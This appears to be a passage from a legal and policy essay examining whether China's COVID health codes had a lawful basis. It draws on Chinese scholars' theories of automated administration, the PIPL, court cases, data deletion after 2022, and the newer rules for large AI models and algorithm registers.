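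Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础* ("On the basis of legitimacy of automated administration"), starts from the powers an agency already has. A system exceeds those powers if it makes the decision in place of the agency, or if automation interferes with people's rights in a new way. These two tests give four types of system, which need different kinds of permission.

| Type of system | Li Qing's example | Permission needed |
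|---|---|---|
| Assists officials, no new interference | Software that suggests the size of a fine | The agency's own review |
| Assists officials, new interference | Traffic cameras; the traffic police app 12123 | For cameras, a law, regulation or government rule; for the app, a law or regulation |
| Replaces officials, benefits the person | Shenzhen's instant online approvals | The person's consent |
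| Replaces officials, interferes with rights | Singapore's electronic road tolls | New authorisation in the specific legislation that created the power |

Li Qing does not discuss health codes and considers the last type almost absent in practice, but a red code looks like an example. It used location records to keep people out of buildings and trains. This interfered with rights in a new way, which alone puts it beyond existing powers. It also took the decision away from officials, since ordinarily nobody examined the file before the colour appeared. The agency wrote the rules and could change any colour by hand, which could be seen as keeping control, but correcting a few cases after a complaint is different from deciding each one.

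On this application, the infectious disease law itself would have had to authorise the software, and the national legislature did not amend it to do so between 2020 and 2022. If the objection about control succeeds, the code belongs to the second type, and a lower-ranking rule might be enough to authorise the software, though it would still not be enough for the confinement.

Whether consent could justify a green code depended on when the code was used. In February 2020, nearly everyone in Zhejiang was shut in and a green code let people out. On Li Qing's scheme, a system that only confers benefits can rest on consent. A year later, most people would have been free to move without any code, so the green code had become a condition on a freedom they otherwise had, and consent could no longer justify it.

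Wang Bin distinguishes algorithms that translate legal rules into code from those that learn their own rules from data. Wang Bin puts health codes in the first group and wrote in 2023 that no Chinese authority had yet let a learning system make discretionary decisions about people by itself. Translating rules into code can also introduce errors. In an experiment that Wang Bin recounts, 52 programmers turned the same traffic rules into software. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed written specification. The programs differed between the groups and even within them. In Colorado, a welfare system introduced in 2004 produced many thousands of wrong decisions, often because programmers had distorted the rules while coding them.

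Wang Bin's remedy is to tie each program to an identifiable legal rule, have lawyers and engineers check the specification, and publish who translated which rule into code. This is feasible for red-light cameras, because the road traffic law forbids driving through a red light and a technical standard requires at least three photographs, showing the car before the stop line, past it and still moving. Wang Bin does not apply the same demand to Chengdu's yellow code, but no statute contains a rule about spending ten minutes in the same map square. The engineers who wrote Hubei's rating rules were helping to make rules as much as translating them.

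Fu sorts automated decisions into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the software applies a rule that leaves no discretion or acts on a finding an official has already made, and informed consent is normally enough. In the middle tier, the software directly applies an agency's rules for interpreting a law or using its discretion, which requires statutory authorisation. Fu puts machine learning in the strictest tier, where a statute must also specify the purpose, conditions and procedure, including human intervention and risk assessment. Fu's reasons are that outside companies usually design such systems, that the training data may be biased, and that a prediction from past cases can miss what is particular about the present one.

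Fu places health codes in the middle tier, citing Shanghai's published colour rules, and so argues that they need statutory authorisation, which consent cannot replace. Applying for a code was nominally voluntary, but people needed one to travel, see a doctor, work or go back to school, so Fu regards their consent as compulsory in fact.

Codes fall in different tiers when each colour is assessed separately. A red code for a confirmed patient resembles the lowest tier because it follows a doctor's diagnosis, whereas one based only on phone records belongs in the middle tier. The known rules were fixed, but if any city trained a model on past infections, its ratings would fall in the strictest tier.

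Fu is more lenient than Li Qing about who may authorise automation. Fu argues that requiring the legislature to approve each system would be too burdensome, and that the State Council or the responsible ministry could instead interpret an existing statute as allowing automation. Such an interpretation would have been fairly easy to issue for the health codes. But this approach works only if the software changes just how an authority exercises a power it already has. Interpreting a statute to let software identify close contacts does not create a power over people who merely shared a map square.

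Zha objects that a machine exercises discretion only in general terms, calculating from past correlations without judging the case in front of it. Fu replies that officials who follow a written scale of penalties also overlook individual circumstances, that software treats like cases alike, and that anyone who objects can ask for human review. With health codes, human review was often a weak safeguard. Wang Bin describes a pop-up in Beijing's app that told users they had crossed paths with a risky place or person. Users couldn't submit evidence to the contrary through the app and had to appeal to staff, which often took a long time, while the pop-up disrupted their daily lives.

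None of these theories can make the red codes in Zhengzhou lawful. Two officials chose to turn depositors' codes red, and the rating rules gave them no ground for it, so this was a manual override that needed its own legal basis and had none. Liang and Liu Tianying (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("Perceptions of algorithmic risk in automated administrative discretion"), treat the affair as a case of automated discretion, but it only looked that way on a depositor's phone.

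### Explanations under the PIPL

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) came into force only in November 2021, after the codes had been running for about 21 months. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. When such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights, the person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made only by automated means. Article 33 extends the law to state organs, subject to the special provisions in its section on them. That section contains no rule on automated decisions. Wang Xixin (2026), in *China*, a country report for the Italian Journal of Public Law, infers from these two articles that Article 24 applies to the state as well, though no provision states this directly.

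Wang Xixin, the law professor who had criticised the Zhengzhou red codes, reports that no national law defines an automated administrative decision and that the term remains an academic one. Neither China's constitution nor any statute gives a general legal basis for such decisions, but no law forbids them, and lawyers generally assume that agencies may automate part of their work. Wang adds that Article 24 leaves "automated decision-making" undefined, though Article 73 of the same law defines it as the automatic analysis or assessment by computer program of matters such as a person's behaviour or health, followed by a decision. A health code clearly involves such analysis or assessment. Whether it also involves a decision again depends on whether the colour is itself a decision or only information. An authority that calls the colour information can say that a human made the decision and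 that the right to refuse does not apply.

If Article 24 applies, then after November 2021 the student in Tianjin whose code turned red and then green without explanation would have had a right to know why. The right to refuse is more limited. It lets a person insist that an official take part in the decision, but the official could still order quarantine.

The PIPL also lets authorities process data without consent when a public health emergency makes this necessary. This provision covers collecting test results and travel records better than it covers confining people to their homes, because permission to process data doesn't include the power to confine anyone. Fu similarly denies that Article 24 can serve as a general legal basis for automated administration. Article 24 regulates decisions that an authority must already have the power to make.

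Jiang and Zheng (2023), in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*, looked for the apps' privacy policies in all 31 provincial-level regions in August and September 2023 and obtained all but Chongqing's. They scored each policy on 71 yes-or-no points drawn from the PIPL and a national standard. The average score was 59.9 per cent, and six apps scored below 40. Compliance was 83.3 per cent for ordinary personal data but 51.4 per cent for sensitive data. Heilongjiang had no real policy, just a box in which users vouched for their own information. Only three of the 30 apps explained any limits on automated decision-making, and the average score on the impact assessment points was 5 per cent.

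These figures measure only what the privacy policies say. An agency might carry out an impact assessment without mentioning it in its policy, or promise deletion and keep the data. The audit also came months after the codes had stopped controlling movement, and ten policies gave no date, so it is hard to tell what users could read in 2022. Some of the lost points are open to dispute. Only one app asked for separate consent to the use of sensitive data, but an authority relying on the emergency ground did not need consent. The silence about automated decisions is more damaging, because people can hardly contest a result without knowing how the software produced it.

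### Suing over an automated decision

Fu and Wang Bin together cite more than a dozen court rulings involving automated systems, most of them about traffic. These rulings contradict a literal reading of Wang Xixin's statement that there has "not been a single judicial case" in China in which a citizen sued the government over automated administrative decision-making.

Some of these disputes were about evidence. In Shanghai, He Kai contested a fine for sounding his car horn, which a camera with acoustic location equipment had recorded. He had some training in acoustics and argued that the sound pattern on the photograph could not be matched to the car. Gao Bin, fined for speeding in the north-eastern city of Xinmin, calculated a lower speed from the photographs and submitted academic papers on radar errors. Both men lost. Wang Xixin could fairly answer that an officer formally imposed these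 fines, so a human made the decisions using evidence from the machines.

That answer does not work for all the rulings. In Changchun, a traffic police system linked to a national database of drug users cancelled a driving licence automatically. In Shenzhen, software marked a car as due for scrapping, and the authority declared its number plates void without notifying the owner. The owner went to court, which agreed that the authority should have given notice but called the failure a minor procedural fault. The law allowed a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for failing to move a car after an accident, but the police platform in Zhuhai was set to 500. The court found a driver's fine unlawful because the police had not weighed all the relevant circumstances.

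Wang Xixin's statement may be true in a narrower form. None of these rulings concerns a health code, and all but one date from before the PIPL, so they are not evidence that anyone has enforced Article 24 against the state. The closest thing to a test of a code was the resident's petition against Henan's health authority over a code that was the wrong colour for three days.

The Zhuhai reasoning would have helped someone given a yellow code under a rigid rule, if a court accepted the colour as a decision. Winning on the facts would have been harder. According to Fu, courts usually defer to the technology and consider only whether the authority broke a legal procedure or whether the result obviously defies logic or science. Wang Bin adds that people tend to learn of an automated finding too late to have kept their own evidence. A driver at least receives a photograph, whereas the Chengdu office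 worker would have needed the patient's phone records as evidence.

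## What outlasted the codes and what they are a precedent for

After China gave up zero-COVID in December 2022, venues soon stopped checking codes at the door, but most of the apps and their data remained. On 12 December the central government shut down the travel card that had tracked people's movements. The health codes belonged to provinces and cities, and the central government let local officials decide what to do with the data, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023).

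### Closing the apps and deleting the data

Most codes simply fell out of use. In February 2023 Guangdong closed some parts of its code, including the portals for elderly people and young children, and said it would destroy the data collected through them. The code itself still worked, according to the Caixin editorial *Disable China's 'Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023). In August 2023 Jiang and Zheng could still open the apps of all 31 provincial-level regions.

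Wuxi, a city of 7.5 million people near Shanghai, went furthest. On 2 March 2023 it held a ceremony to delete a first batch of one billion items of personal data from testing, contact tracing and checks on arrivals, and it shut more than 40 local apps. *Wuxi deletes COVID-related personal data* (Cang, 2023) quotes a city data official, Yan Chunshui, who called deletion one of the most effective ways to prevent leaks. Thornton notes that in August 2022 a hacker had already offered to sell the details of 48.5 million users of Shanghai's code for $4,000.

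Wuxi invited an outside auditor and a notary to witness the deletion. Gan reports in *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data* that CNN could not independently verify it. Witnesses can confirm that staff wiped particular servers, but they cannot rule out other copies, and health code data had been shared widely. In 2020 New York Times reporters found that Hangzhou's code sent users' locations and an identifying number to a server the police controlled. Of the 30 privacy policies that Jiang and Zheng audited, 22 included a promise to delete or anonymise data after a set period, but only two included a promise to tell third parties to delete it or stop using it.

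Other governments ended their systems more decisively, at least officially. Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023, and Singapore said it had deleted the identifiable data from its two systems. Macao set a date for switching off its own health code and promised to delete personal details and visit records, according to Macao News' *Delete that Health Code app. It won't work from Monday* (2023).

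Some people in China also wanted the data deleted. Zhao Hong, a law professor quoted in Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*, argued that the codes had lost their legitimacy and that only complete deletion was safe, because anonymised records can still expose people. Delegates to the national legislature and its advisory body proposed deletion or anonymisation in March 2023. But few places followed Wuxi, according to Thornton, who believes that many local governments wanted to keep the powers they had gained. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst quoted by Gan, said instead that the data were messy, the apps were expensive, and cities had not yet got round to deletion. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials are keeping a database deliberately or have forgotten it. Schaefer's explanation was more convincing in March 2023 than it would be now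 for any city that still holds the data.

### Plans for a permanent code

Officials had thought about keeping the codes almost from the start. The national standards of April 2020 were already written with long-term use in mind. On 22 May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed a personal health index from 0 to 100, based on medical records, check-ups and daily habits, with a colour that shaded from green to red. Walking 15,000 steps would add five points, and smoking five cigarettes would subtract three. On the sample screens Zhao describes in *When Health Code becomes Health Gradient*, one person scored 88 and a company scored 78. The company's score was calculated from its employees' steps, sleep, annual check-ups and control of chronic disease.

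Many social media users objected that the index would expose private medical data and invite discrimination, and Hangzhou seems never to have launched it. The objection was strong, because sleeping badly does not infect other people, so the index could not be justified as a way to limit contagion. Rating companies would also have given employers a motive to pry into their employees' health.

Suzhou, another city near Shanghai, got as far as a trial. On 3 September 2020 it added a "civilisation code" to its health code app, with points for obeying traffic rules and volunteering. Residents with high scores were to get priority access to public services. People asked how children and the elderly were supposed to earn points, and the city ended the trial after three days. Both schemes were attempts at function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one it was introduced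 for. Public anger seems to have been enough to stop both.

Less provocative conversions survived. Thornton writes that Shanghai took its code offline in January 2023, but according to the headline she cites, the city only removed a separate code for PCR tests and told residents to use the main one instead. That fits an August report in Bloomberg Businessweek that Shanghai would turn its health code into a permanent city code. In September 2022, Guangdong's police introduced a residence code, which links a person's ID number and address and which people can use to enter libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton argues that this code gives officials an easy way to keep out "key populations", groups the authorities want to watch, though she documents no case of this.

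According to Jiang and Zheng, the central government also planned to give every citizen an electronic health file and a "multifunctional health code" by 2025. The code would serve as an index to medical information for treatment, prevention and rehabilitation. This raises serious privacy questions, but such a code differs from the COVID health codes, which determined whether people could leave home.

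### Rival accounts of the precedent

Defenders of the codes can argue that they did what an emergency measure should: they helped cities reopen, got agencies to share data, and stopped controlling movement when the policy ended. *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022) reviews surveys in which most people backed the codes and trusted the government with their data more than they trusted companies. In one, trust in the national government rose from 95 per cent in 2018 to 98 per cent in 2020. Yu also describes how officials changed the rules after videos of elderly people being refused service caused an outcry. But people in China have reasons to be careful when answering survey questions about the government, and Thornton thinks opinion had shifted by the end of 2022, after data leaks and harsh lockdowns.

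Another argument in the codes' favour is that software leaves local officials less room for favouritism. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, report that the government expects automation to reduce local discretion, and with it corruption, among other benefits. The Zhengzhou red-code case counts against that expectation, because the software let two officials stop more than a thousand people at once.

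Human Rights Watch saw the codes as a step towards automated social control. In the far-western region of Xinjiang, the authorities had already used biometric and other data to judge the political loyalty of Turkic Muslims and decide how freely they could move. The health codes made movement depend on a rating for about 700 million people, under criteria nobody could inspect, and passed location data to the police. On this view, once a whole country is used to showing a colour to enter places, officials can use the codes for social control just by changing what the colour measures. The best evidence for this view is that officials in Zhengzhou did so.

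However, the police did not need the codes to build up surveillance. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, found that procurement notices for surveillance equipment and services grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and that authorities in a third of all counties bought some in 2019 alone. In December 2022 officials gave up the routine colour checks, the part of the system that most resembled surveillance in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's reading would be much stronger if there were a documented case of police using old health code data against someone after that date, but Thornton, who looked at what local governments did with the codes afterwards, describes none.

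Thornton argues that the pandemic mainly strengthened the state at neighbourhood level. Since 2004 Chinese cities have been dividing neighbourhoods into cells of roughly 10,000 square metres, each with its own staff, who collect information on residents and pass it to higher authorities. This system is called "grid management", and by the end of 2016, 93 per cent of communities reported having it. During the pandemic grid workers enforced quarantines and helped seal off compounds without any legal power to do so, and the codes made it look as if their orders applied a technical standard. Thornton also cites plans in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen to give neighbourhood bodies more staff, equipment or powers.

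This explains why the codes worked differently from one compound to the next, and why much of the apparatus remained after they ended. It explains less about who controlled the colour ratings. As the cases in Changsha and Zhengzhou showed, neighbourhood bodies gained power over households and entry to buildings, but higher authorities kept the power to set a person's colour.

Cong argues that the codes changed how the state governs in a way that privacy law alone cannot address. Privacy law covers how an authority collects, uses and stores personal data. Even if Chengdu had obtained everyone's consent, kept the phone records secure and deleted them on time, the office worker would still have received a yellow code for sharing a map square with a stranger. Deleting the records does not resolve Cong's objection either, because a city can write the same rule again if it can still get location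 data. Cong's account depends the least of the four on what happened to the apps, but it is also the hardest to test, since it concerns a method that officials could use again rather than one they are known to be using.

### Large models in government offices

Chinese authorities have since turned to large AI models, which are trained on huge collections of examples to generate text and analyse images or data. The main official guidance is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with the state planning agency in October 2025. It lists 13 uses, from answering residents' questions to predicting disasters. The most relevant here is "assisted law enforcement", in which a model searches for leads, finds the relevant law and similar cases, and recommends how to handle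 the case.

The guidelines require government departments to keep models in a "supportive" role, but they do not appear to guarantee human review. To prevent false output, departments should take reasonable measures "including manual review", automatic risk controls and checks of one model's answers against another's. A department could apparently use only the two automatic methods. The guidelines do not require departments to give reasons to someone affected by a model's recommendation, or to offer an appeal. They provide for user feedback, but as a way to improve the model. For an explanation, people would have to rely on other law, such as the PIPL.

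Yu and Creemers cite a scale of automation that runs from presenting data, through supporting human decisions, to making decisions automatically. A red code given under fixed rules was close to the automated end. The law enforcement assistant is meant to support an officer's decision, but if the officer always accepted its advice, the software would in effect decide and the officer would only assist, as with traffic camera fines.

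Official enthusiasm for AI already extends beyond a supportive role. The regulator encourages departments to explore AI agents, which *政务智能体发展研究报告* ("Research report on the development of government AI agents"; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University, 2025) defines as systems that perceive their surroundings, decide independently, use tools and carry out tasks. An agent that decides independently is hard to fit into a supportive role. According to the report, government agents are moving from proof of concept to use at scale.

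The guidelines also direct county governments to use models from the level above instead of building their own. By contrast, each city wrote its own rules for the health codes. Shared models should prevent some of the incompatibility seen among the health codes, but a fault in a provincial model could affect every county that uses it.

Police purchasing is better documented than office use. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, examines procurement in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment there and are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology, mostly through Chinese distributors. The contracts show what the police ordered, which is not always what they used.

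Uniview, one of the main manufacturers in Kondi's study, also sent engineers to the February 2020 meeting at which Hangzhou's Yuhang district planned its health code, according to Thornton. A shared supplier does not show that one project led to the other. It is also hard to tell from the contracts whether the codes changed what the police bought, because only Inner Mongolia's records go back years before the codes. Xinjiang's begin in September 2020, after the codes had arrived. Tatlow and Feng (2026) list these dates in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* and put the total at about 346,000 records.

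Hong Kong announced plans in September 2026 for an AI-powered "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The organisation lists the plan among its surveillance concerns, but the plan is not yet evidence of how officials will treat people.

### Would a health code have to be registered?

A public register of algorithms might at least reveal that such systems exist. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's register with Britain's. In China, companies must file technical details and a security self-assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers all AI services open to the public. A company that fails to file may not launch the service. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. The public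 sees only basic details, such as each algorithm's name, owner and purpose, which the regulator releases in batches as Word documents.

A health code would probably not have to be in the register, which covers private providers, because local governments wrote and ran the ratings. Someone could argue that Alibaba and Tencent provided the service because they hosted it, but the register's categories, such as recommendation, search and content filtering, don't fit a quarantine rule well. For common uses such as answering questions, the 2025 guidelines tell departments to choose models that companies have filed with the regulator. A chatbot explaining why someone's code was red would therefore need a registered model, even though the rule that turned the code red would probably not need to be registered.

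Britain's register covers public bodies, and its early pilot entries included QCovid, a model that rated patients' risk from COVID. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool, even a simple rule-based one, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The British health ministry would therefore have to register a health code and explain how it worked. The requirement would not apply to a code run by a city council, though, and China's codes were local.

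Even where registration is compulsory in Britain, nobody checks the entries, and a department that fails to register a tool faces no penalty. Two police forces published a record in 2022 for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, and promised to add an impact assessment before using it. By 2025 the record still had no impact assessment, and Pi and colleagues had to use other sources to learn that the forces had put the tool on hold.

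### Where the comparison is weak

People put up with the health codes partly because they were an emergency measure, whereas AI in government offices is meant to be permanent. The public reaction to Hangzhou's health index and Suzhou's civilisation code is therefore a better guide to what people will accept in ordinary times than their support for the health codes in 2020, though those two schemes scored people unusually openly.

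The codes were also mostly data matching, simple enough for people to work around. Yu retells a story that circulated on WeChat in August 2021 about a flight to Lhasa that was diverted by bad weather to Chengdu, where there was an outbreak. The captain advised the passengers to keep their phones off so that no record would place them in the city. They did, and their codes stayed green. Even if the story was exaggerated, everyone in it understood the rule. A large model has no such rule for people to work out, and it can make errors that location matching cannot, such as inventing a fact about a case.

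Above all, people could see their own rating. The depositors in Zhengzhou discovered the misuse within days by comparing their screens with those of relatives and fellow passengers. A model's recommendation to a police officer may stay in a case file that the person it concerns never sees. If the police had used a model to pick out the depositors and then sent officers to their homes, the depositors would have had no red codes to photograph.
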